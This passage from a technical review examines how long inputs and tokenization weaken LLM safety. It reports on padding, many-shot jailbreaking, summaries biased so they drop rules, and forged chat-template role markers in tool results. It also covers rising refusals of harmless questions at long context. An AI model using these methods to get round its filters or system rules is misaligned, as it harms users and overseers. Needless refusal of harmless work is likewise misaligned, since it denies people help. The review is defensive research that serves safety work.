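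| Insults to the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Cleaning the input was enough for harmful requests, but only fine-tuning stopped the insults. Fine-tuning also flattened the power law, and on some tests extra examples stopped helping the attacker at all. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the made-up labels in their training data. Another possible reason is that their training attacks were as long as their test attacks, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30.

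The model could read only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers couldn't test it at 256 shots. They expected jailbreaks to return at about that number, based on extrapolating from one test. They also suspect that the model was too small to understand the made-up labels. If so, cleaning would help a larger model less. The drawbacks for users were modest. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, but in long ordinary conversations Claude preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time.

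### SafeEnd adds one refusal at the end

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tried this against a 205-shot attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Placing examples of refusals before the attack lowered its success rate only to 54%, but placing warnings before and after the attack lowered the rate to 2%. They left open how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

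*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes SafeEnd, a defence that needs only one example. Software ends every message with the same short exchange, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. The table gives attack success rates for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests.

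| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 shots, but elsewhere it puts Llama's 63.5% at 64 shots and reports that Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 shots. Some of the undefended figures therefore seem to come from longer attacks, which would exaggerate the improvement at 32 shots. With SafeEnd, the rates stayed about as low up to 256 shots.

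Reading a refusal just before answering made the models only slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. On a similar set called OKTest, they rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. Scores for mathematics, science and long documents fell by less than one point. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot request.

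Chen and colleagues explain the defence with a theory in which reading an example acts like a small step of fine-tuning on it. Let *Z* be the model's internal state for the harmful request, *Lᵢ* the training loss on example *i*, and η the size of the step. To a first approximation, *N* harmful examples shift the state by:

Δ*Z* ≈ −(η/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*Z* · ∇*Lᵢ*

The gradients (∇) are taken over the model's weights. In support of this theory, the researchers found that the state for a fixed harmful request moved steadily toward the region for harmless requests as the number of examples increased from one to 16. Under this theory, a refusal shifts the state in the opposite direction.

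The theory has serious gaps. Its first-order approximation holds only for small shifts, but a successful jailbreak requires a large one. The formula also averages over the examples, so 100 similar ones should move the state about as far as one does, unless η grows with their number. Finally, Llama and Qwen process each token using only the tokens before it, so a refusal placed after the request can affect only what the model computes next, not the state already computed for that request.

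A simpler explanation is that the last text before the answer has the most influence. The attack succeeded on Llama 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. This would also explain why the refusals that Anil and colleagues placed before the attack had so little effect.

Chen and colleagues tested only existing attacks and left more adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knows that every message ends with the same exchange could tailor the message to it. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve other defences with adaptive attacks, so a 4% success rate for fixed attacks is promising but not something to rely on.

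### Padding with harmless text

Padding works without any examples of bad behaviour. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a harmful request at the start of a prompt and followed it with harmless passages on related subjects, written by a small model. They tested 80 requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if the answer fulfilled the request, so muddled answers did not count.

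| Model | Attack success, request alone | Attack success, with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Mistral refused less often as the padding grew, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests.

Part of the reason may be dilution, the loss of influence a passage suffers as the text around it grows. A model gives each token *j* a relevance score *sⱼ* and turns the scores into attention weights:

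weight of *j* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*)

The weights always add up to one, so, as Liao (2025) explains in *Overcoming State Inertia*, a passage tends to lose weight as more tokens compete with it. If all tokens scored equally, a 500-token system prompt would have half the weight in a 1,000-token input but only 0.5% in a 100,000-token one. Real models learn to score important tokens higher, which offsets some of the loss. (Guard models can suffer from dilution too.)

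Shah and colleagues found that the meaning of the padding mattered, which dilution alone doesn't explain. Random web code had much less effect than related passages of the same length. The researchers think a model largely ignores irrelevant text, while related text draws attention away from the harmful request. The nonsense that worked for Kim and colleagues came with a jailbreaking instruction, which may be why it succeeded. Padding helped the attacker most when the request came before it and much less when the request came at the end.

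### Refusals can also rise with length

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how padding affects agents, since agents accumulate long inputs in normal use. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent with simulated tools harmful multi-step tasks and harmless counterparts. They padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, related encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions, placed before or after the task.

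Random text placed after the task affected the models' refusal rates differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results describe a drop by half. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell slightly as the padding grew, then rose near the limit of its context window. GPT-5 refused nearly every harmful task from the start, and its rate did not fall.

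Long inputs also made some agents incompetent, so a lower refusal rate did not always mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, although its maker advertises a context window of two million tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the added refusals were unrelated to safety training. They also found that a few agents refused only after starting the task, when they may already have called tools.

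*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gives further reason not to treat refusals as a measure of safety. Its tests used questions containing a false assumption that a good assistant should correct. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% of them at 128,000. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000. The questions were not dangerous, so the refusals made the models less useful without protecting anyone.

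The broadest test of padding on newer models is by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They hid 100 harmful requests in up to 64,000 tokens of other text and ended each prompt with a neutral question that asked the model to put the information together. In one version the request appeared in full. In others they split it into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. The table gives the share of safe outcomes for complete requests and for the version with four fragments:

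| Model | Complete, no padding | Complete, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no padding | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 28% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 18% | 14% |
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 95% | 52% | 40% |

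Padding barely affected most models when the request appeared in full, though it clearly affected Gemini 3 Flash. Splitting the request into fragments, which changes its wording, did far more damage, even in a short prompt. Longer prompts usually increased that damage, but Qwen3-Next's figure for fragments improved from 29% to 64% as the prompt grew. The older experiments with small models therefore overstate the effect of harmless padding alone on stronger models, but they remain relevant to developers who use small models because they are cheap.

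Developers have a few partial defences against padding. Shah and colleagues recommend placing the user's request at the end of the prompt, after any documents. This is easy when the documents arrive separately, but not when a user pastes everything into one message. Fu and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer increased refusals, though it took more computation and some unsafe answers remained. SafeEnd might also help, because position matters so much, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on harmless padding.

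A length limit helps defend against both padding and many-shot attacks. Anthropic calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but rejects it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A product can set narrower limits. An email assistant may need a large window for a week's mail but have no reason to accept a single message of 70,000 tokens. Such a limit won't stop every attack, since some that Kim and colleagues tried worked best at around 1,000 tokens. Long inputs also cost more to process, which gives operators a second reason to limit them.

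### When the context window overflows

In an overflow, the software removes rules from the input, and the model's training no longer matters. Suppose the email assistant has a window of 10,000 tokens and its software keeps 1,000 free for the answer. Leaving tool descriptions aside, the system prompt takes 500 tokens, the conversation so far takes 2,500, and a new email takes 6,500. The total is 9,500 tokens, 500 more than the 9,000 available. If the software cuts the oldest text, it removes the whole system prompt, including the rule against sending messages without asking. This attack is purely structural because it works whatever the email is about, and the same overflow can happen by accident.

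The main ways to handle an overflow have different consequences:

| Policy | What happens to the rules | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | They stay in place | It stops until someone shortens the input |
| Cut the oldest text | The system prompt may go first | It continues, possibly with no warning |
| Cut the oldest text but pin the system prompt | The developer's rules stay; the user's earlier instructions may go | It continues, possibly with no warning |
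| Summarize the earlier text | They survive only if the summary keeps them | It can continue for hours |

Pinning the system prompt means the software never cuts it and puts it back at the start of every request. In the example, the software would remove 500 tokens of conversation instead. This is a simple fix for the worst failure, but those 500 tokens might include the user's instruction not to write to anyone outside the company.

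Rejecting inputs that are too long protects the rules best, but it lets a stranger block the assistant with one enormous email. A limit on each email avoids this, because the software can set that message aside and process the rest. Under any policy, the software should count the tokens of the whole input, including tool results, before each run of the model. An agent's input can overflow in the middle of a task.

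Agents that work for hours can fill their context window, so they condense earlier text to keep going, which researchers call context compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) distinguishes cutting old text, deleting less informative tokens, and having a language model write a summary. It describes summarization as the standard method in most systems, citing OpenAI and Anthropic among others. The summary replaces the original, so anything it leaves out no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. Agents may also compact before the window is full, because models tend to perform worse on very long inputs.

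Summaries appear to lose rules more easily than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover some lost details by rereading its files, but a prohibition the user gave only in conversation may not be in any file. The agent could therefore break a rule while producing the right program, and a benchmark that checks only the program would count that as a success.

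An attacker can make such losses more likely. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a "Compaction-Eviction Attack", in which hostile text biases the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule. A detector that looks for commands to misuse a tool could miss this attack, because the hostile text only has to get the rule left out. The harmful step may come later, from an agent that no longer has the rule in its input.

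Some systems compress a long passage with an encoder, a separate model that converts the text into a shorter set of internal values instead of a written summary. The main model reads these values in place of tokens. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested two such designs and found that both substantially weakened refusals of harmful prompts, including those in HarmBench and AdvBench, while the models still answered almost all safe prompts. Testing only ordinary questions would therefore not have revealed the problem.

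Pinning protects the system prompt from being summarized as well as cut, if the software adds the original text back after each compaction. A product could also store the user's prohibitions separately and restore them word for word. Pinning does not prevent dilution, because the model still divides its attention between the prompt and everything else in the window. Liao proposes a change inside the model that addresses this. It lowers the attention scores of older conversation by 0.5 × (turns ago) / 8 and leaves the system prompt's scores alone. Text from 16 turns ago then has about 37% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the system prompt. Liao designed this to help models keep up with changing facts in a conversation, not to stop attackers, and it requires access to the model's internals.

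The permission systems described earlier don't rely on the context window. If ordinary code blocks payments to unknown accounts, the block still applies after a summary has dropped every mention of it.

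## How input length affects safety filters

Long inputs can also defeat the safety filters around a model. A filter may accept less text than the model does, which leaves part of the input unchecked. Even a filter that processes all of the text may miss a short harmful passage, because the harmless text around it changes the result.

### How much text deployed filters accept

Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's current injection detector, can process only 512 tokens at a time, or about 400 words. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* advises developers to split longer text and scan the pieces in parallel. If a product instead gave the detector only the first 512 tokens of each email, the model would read the rest unchecked.

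Azure Prompt Shields accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totaling up to 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. The troubleshooting advice in Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* links longer text to a "bad request" error. Returning an error is safer than checking only part of a document, as long as the application doesn't respond by skipping the check.

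Google's Model Armor has the largest stated limit of the four filters. The *Model Armor release notes* show its injection filter's limit rising from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026. The many-shot prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens described earlier would still slightly exceed it. When the limit was 2,000, Google Cloud warned that longer text would make detection less accurate without returning an error. Now, according to Google Cloud, the filter reports a match if it finds an attack in over-length text, and otherwise reports that it skipped the check. A product that blocks only matches would therefore let the skipped text through.

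Amazon Bedrock Guardrails limits how much text it processes per second. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) raised the quota for several text filters from 25 to 200 text units per second in two US regions. A text unit is 1,000 characters, according to a guide by the vendor Wring. The software developer giulio-leone reports in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429* that a single call of more than 25,000 characters fails with a "too many requests" error. That threshold matches the old quota of 25 units per second, so the error probably comes from the rate quota rather than a separate length limit.

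| Filter | Most text per check | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens (about 2,000 characters) | The developer has to split it |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters of prompt, plus 10,000 of documents | Error |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens (about 262,000 characters) | "Match found" or "execution skipped" |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Depends on the quota per second | Error when a call exceeds the quota |

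Microsoft's version of spotlighting, another defence, rewrites documents in Base64 to mark them as untrusted. This makes them about a third longer, and Microsoft warns that it can push large documents over input limits.

### LongGuard's test of 15 guard models

A large input limit doesn't guarantee that a filter will find a short passage in a long text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested this with passages labelled safe or unsafe from 17 existing benchmarks, including both users' prompts and models' answers. They surrounded each passage with Wikipedia text to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words, and varied the passage's position and whether the added text was on a related subject. A guard model was right if it gave the whole text the same label as the passage.

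The researchers count 15 guard models, but two Qwen models appear twice, under a strict and a loose setting. On average, the share of unsafe passages caught fell by 50 points. The table shows seven of the 15 and the average of them all:

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
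| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 43.8% | 23.0% |

More than half of the average loss had occurred by 4,096 words, about the length of a long email thread or a short report. The guard models' accuracy on safe text rose by an average of 1.3 points. At the longest length, ShieldGemma labelled every text safe, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have seen no errors.

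WildGuard failed partly because it gave no readable verdict on 40% of the 32,768-word inputs, and the researchers counted each of these as a mistake. A product that blocks text when it gets no verdict would stop some of the unsafe passages WildGuard missed, but it would also block safe text.

The average for six of the guard models still fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia. Filler on a related subject made unsafe passages slightly easier to detect than unrelated filler did. Shah and colleagues found that related filler weakened a model's own refusals more than unrelated filler did, so an attacker who chooses filler to suit the main model may make the unsafe text slightly easier for the guard model to detect.

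These were all open-weight guard models that look mainly for harmful content. They didn't include any of the four filters in the first table, so the results don't show how often Model Armor would find an injection in a 60,000-token input, but they are a good reason to test it at that length.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes a text longer and also reduces the unsafe passage's share of it. To separate these effects, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of texts in which copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole length. The averages below count each Qwen model once, at its strict setting:

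| Length | Passage in harmless filler | Passage repeated throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 76.04% | 85.41% |
| 32,768 words | 25.10% | 67.50% |
| Change | −50.94 points | −17.91 points |

Length alone therefore accounts for about a third of the fall, and dilution for most of the rest. This split is approximate because repeating the passage gives a guard model many chances to detect it, which may hide some of length's effect. But the passage's share of the text also predicted detection within the main test. Guard models caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts when the passage made up at least half of the text, and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

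### From attention to score to decision

The researchers then looked inside six guard models. Each gives its verdict as a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing it, the model computes a score ℓ for each possible word, and the verdict depends on the difference:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". If "safe" and "unsafe" were the only possible words, a margin of 2 would mean an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 would mean 27%.

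The model computes these scores at the last token of its input, using attention to draw on the preceding text. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the attention from that token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The average margin shrank in all six models, and in several models the margin became negative for many unsafe texts. When the unsafe passage filled the whole text, its share of attention rose and the margins mostly held steady.

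Attention, margin and detection rate were still correlated after the researchers adjusted for length, but two interventions give better evidence of cause. Hiding the filler from the guard models raised detection on long texts from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing them an equal amount of random filler in place of the unsafe passage lowered detection to 24.0%, so a shorter input helps only if it still contains that passage.

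The other intervention changed the attention directly. A model has many attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, and a small number of them account for much of its ability to pick out unsafe passages. Multiplying those heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so attention in these heads affects the verdict. But the increase was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler, so other parts of the model probably matter too.

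### Chunked checks and sharpened attention

Chen, Wu and Hu tested two remedies that need no retraining. One, chunked detection, splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and flags the whole text if the model labels any piece unsafe. A harmful sentence makes up far more of a 128-word chunk than of a 30,000-word document, so chunking reverses most of the dilution.

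The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, changes how the selected heads turn relevance scores *sⱼ* into weights:

weight of *j* = exp(*sⱼ*/τ) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*/τ)

Ordinary attention has τ = 1, and a smaller τ exaggerates differences between scores. A token that scores one point higher than another normally gets 2.7 times the weight, but with τ = 0.5 it gets 7.4 times. In long texts, the selected heads still score unsafe passages above the filler, so lowering τ shifts some attention from the filler back to those passages.

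The best settings varied, so the researchers chose them separately for each guard model, text length and type of text (prompt or answer). They applied a remedy only when the ordinary check found nothing unsafe. The table shows averages across six guard models. For tests that include safe texts, it reports the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

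| Test | Measure | No remedy | Chunks | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Share caught | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Harmful requests in padding | Share caught | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long answers, first set | F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Long answers, second set | F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |

Chunking gained an average of 22 points and sharpening gained 13. The perfect score on many-shot jailbreaking is limited evidence, because that test contained no safe texts and many-shot prompts have harmful examples throughout. One guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, originally caught only 10.6% of these prompts because the examples led it to write something other than a verdict 88% of the time. Many-shot prompts can therefore disrupt a guard model as well as the model it protects.

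The benefit also depends on the guard model. Chunking improved NemotronGuardV3 by 40 points but did not improve PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. None of the attacks were adapted to the remedies.

At the longest length, chunking made the guard models process 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check, while sharpening made them process 1.8 times as many. Sharpening requires access to the guard model's internals, so a developer who rents a filter from Microsoft or Google can use only chunking.

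### Why chunking raises more false alarms

Each chunk is another chance for a mistake. A document of 32,768 tokens makes 64 chunks of 512 tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁴ ≈ 27%

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per chunk, the detector would wrongly flag 47% of such documents. Meta reports that Llama Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of English jailbreaks at that 1% rate. To wrongly flag only 1% of such documents, the developer would need a rate of about 0.016% per chunk, and a detector set to achieve that would miss more attacks.

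Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the share of documents flagged lower than the formula predicts. A computer security manual, for example, might trigger the detector in twenty places and a novel in none. In LongGuard's measurements, false alarms rose from 14.2% with a single 512-word chunk to 34.9% with 64 chunks, or about 0.4% for each additional chunk. That is close to the rate in the example, but the filler was Wikipedia text that several guard models had already passed as safe, so ordinary mail would probably cause more false alarms. Smaller chunks did worse, with 64-word chunks producing false alarms on 75.5% of safe texts at the longest length.

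Chunking also takes time. Meta reports 92.4 milliseconds per check on an Nvidia A100 processor, so 64 checks in a row would take about six seconds. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but needs more hardware.

TrueFoundry's gateway software, which passes requests from companies' products to AI services, splits text into chunks of at most 9,500 characters, preferably at paragraph breaks, and checks up to ten at once with Azure Prompt Shields. If Prompt Shields flags any chunk, the gateway blocks the whole request. A product could instead remove only the flagged chunk, so that one false alarm wouldn't block an entire document.

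Chunk-by-chunk checks can miss an instruction spread over many chunks, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, point out.

### Checking the whole input, checking the output, or refusing

A check of the whole input can in principle connect distant parts of a text, but dilution makes it less sensitive to a short passage, so checking both the whole text and its pieces works better than either check alone. LongGuard does both, splitting a text only after the ordinary check has passed it. The choice of guard model also matters. Without any remedy, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught more unsafe passages at 32,768 words than LlamaGuard3 did at 256.

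An output check examines what the model wrote, so it doesn't need to find the attack in the input. This is most useful when a long document leads to a short answer. Dilution also affects long answers, as the last two tests in LongGuard's table show, and current models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. An agent's output also includes tool calls, which permission rules cover better than a filter for harmful content does.

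Developers also have to turn output checks on. TrueFoundry applies Prompt Shields only to requests, and Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that checks only input by default. With output checks on, Kong's gateway can collect a streamed answer in batches of, say, 50 tokens and send each to Amazon's filter. Smaller batches let the gateway stop a bad answer sooner, but they require more calls and give the filter less context for each decision, as chunking does.

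The strictest policy is to refuse any text that the filter can't fully inspect. Ordinary code can enforce this by counting characters. The *Input Length Limit Guardrail* for Drupal websites blocks input above a set length, 5,000 characters by default, and can count either the last message or the whole conversation. With Amazon's filter, software can compare the number of characters checked with the total, both defined in AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. If they differ and the developer didn't exclude any text on purpose, part of the input went unchecked.

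The same policy has to cover checks that fail. API7's AISIX gateway, described in *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, blocks a request by default if Microsoft's filter returns an error or takes too long. Allowing the request instead would keep the product running during an outage, but anyone who could make the filter fail could then get text past it.

Refusing long text prevents users from getting help with contracts or research papers. If a user wants an oversized email summarized anyway, the product could give it to a model with no tools and no access to other mail, like CaMeL's quarantined model, though an injection could still distort the summary.

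## Forged role markers and unusual tokenization

How an input is tokenized can matter as much as its length. A tokenizer can encode the same characters as ordinary text or as the special tokens that mark roles in the chat template. An email that forges these markers may therefore work on one server and fail on another that runs the same model, if the two servers tokenize the markers differently.

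### One string, two encodings

Only the chat template is supposed to insert control tokens, but many servers don't enforce this. In Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, every message begins with a control token written as twelve characters. If a stranger types those characters in an email, the tokenizer can produce either that single control token or six ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that both versions decode to the same text, so the request and the logs look the same either way.

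The confusion arises because a typical server combines the template and the messages into one string before tokenizing it. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, explain that the tokenizer first looks for reserved strings in a table and only then splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. It can't distinguish a marker that came from the template from one that came from the email. The remedy is safe encoding, in which the server turns any control strings in outside text into ordinary tokens.

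Yang and colleagues tested the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models, and every one turned a typed marker into a control token by default. Zhan and colleagues found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, did the same for both user messages and tool results. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already publicly compared the weakness to SQL injection in August 2024, as Willison (2024) reported in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. Companies that serve their own models can reject such strings or encode them safely, so organizations that run open-weight models are the most exposed.

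### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested forged markers in indirect prompt injection by wrapping an ordinary injected command in the target model's own role markers, so that it looked like new system and user messages inside a tool result. Across six open-weight models on AgentDojo, the plain command succeeded an average of 5.18% of the time, and the same command in forged markers succeeded 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result, the markers raised the average from 15.13% to 45.90%.

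ChatInject's gain over the plain attack varied widely by model. On AgentDojo, it raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 51.4% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama 4 Maverick. Kimi K2 also completed fewer of its users' tasks, finishing 71.5% under the plain attack and 35.0% under ChatInject.

Forged markers also let an attacker fit a whole fake conversation into one email. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which an assistant comes to agree that the attacker's task is necessary. On AgentDojo, these dialogues succeeded about 20% of the time with plain "user" and "assistant" labels and 39% of the time with the target model's own markers.

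An attacker doesn't need to know the target model's exact chat template. Markers from gpt-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and markers from Grok-2 raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemma's markers barely helped against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.2% to 10.3%). A marker from another model usually isn't a control token in the target's vocabulary, so at least part of its effect probably comes from looking like a role marker.

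Deleting exact copies of the markers is a weak defence, because altered markers can still work. Chang and colleagues changed 10% of the template's characters at random, and the attacks were still more effective than plain injections on all three models they tried. A filter that matches only the original markers would have missed the altered ones.

### Changing the tokens without changing the text

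ChatInject changes the text and the tokens together, so its results can't show which one makes the attack effective. Zhan and colleagues separated the two by sending token IDs directly to four families of open-weight models. Every version of a prompt contained the same characters, and only the encoding of the forged markers differed.

Safe encoding also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and the extra tokens might weaken the attack by themselves. The researchers therefore made a control version that kept the control tokens and added the same number of tokens by cutting up ordinary words in the tool result. They then calculated:

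Δ = success with control tokens at matched length − success with ordinary tokens

The extra tokens alone changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points, while replacing the control tokens usually changed it far more. The success rates below come from 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a harmful action, and the last column gives the difference in 400 data theft cases.

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as control tokens | Δ, harmful action | Δ, data theft |
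|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 points | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 points | 65.5 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 points | 39.3 points |

Safe encoding cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. On Llama and Seed-OSS, a command with safely encoded forged markers succeeded less often than the same command with no markers.

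Qwen3-8B behaved differently because it responded to how the markers looked. Capitalizing one letter in each safely encoded marker lowered attack success by a further 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but changed it by less than 10 on the other models. Qwen3-8B also seems to infer the fake message boundary while reasoning. With reasoning off, attack success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with control tokens rose slightly.

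To find out where a control token's influence comes from, the researchers kept Llama's prompts the same and replaced only the vector at each marker, which is the list of learned numbers the model uses to represent that token. The attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vector, 96.1% with the vector of a different control token, and 98.4% with the vector of the most similar ordinary token. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

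Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the training of chat models, in which control tokens appear only at real message boundaries, so their vectors come to signal the start of a new message. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version favoured the control token more than the version without that tuning.

An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found almost no effect. Splitting the markers on Qwen3-8B lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result with that measure, although the same split reduced the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. To take this measurement, researchers start a tool call for the model and record only how likely it is to name the attacker's tool next, so the probability can stay near 100% even if the model would not have made a call on its own.

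The effect is smaller on complete agent tasks, where attacks succeed less often to begin with. On AgentDojo, the difference was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. For Llama-3.1-8B in the banking setting, safe encoding cut attack success from 22.5% to 6.7% and left the share of completed user tasks about the same.

### Tool markers that the standard option misses

Safe encoding usually relies on "split_special_tokens", an option in the tokenizer software of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The option splits only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Many developers declare their role markers special but not the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The option doesn't split those other markers, even though agents read most of their untrusted text between tool markers.

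Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one such marker. Yang and colleagues similarly found that 56.6% of a different selection of 256 models remained open to forgery with the option on. The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and 72.2% for DeepSeek models, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

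The missed markers are less dangerous than role markers, but they still matter. Zhan and colleagues built a forgery from tool markers alone and tested it on the four models that had them. Its success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than that of a forged system message. Encoding the tool markers as ordinary text lowered the rate by a further 9.4 to 19.9 points. The standard option doesn't provide this reduction.

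### Imitation markers made of ordinary text

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested forged messages on models whose tool results could not contain control tokens. They call the attack role spoofing, because text in a tool result impersonates the user. The attack combines imitation markers with a request phrased like a user's.

Their own set of test tasks covers bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. They drew the attacker's tasks and the user's tasks from the same pool, so the content of the attacker's task gave a model little reason to refuse it. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on five of the six models.

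They also ran it on AgentDojo's office workspace, where some of the attacker's tasks are openly malicious and a model might refuse them from anyone. To allow for this, they measured how often each model carried out the same tasks at the real user's request:

ratio = share carried out when injected / share carried out when the user asked

| Model | Success on their own tasks | AgentDojo, user asked | AgentDojo, injected | Ratio |
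|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
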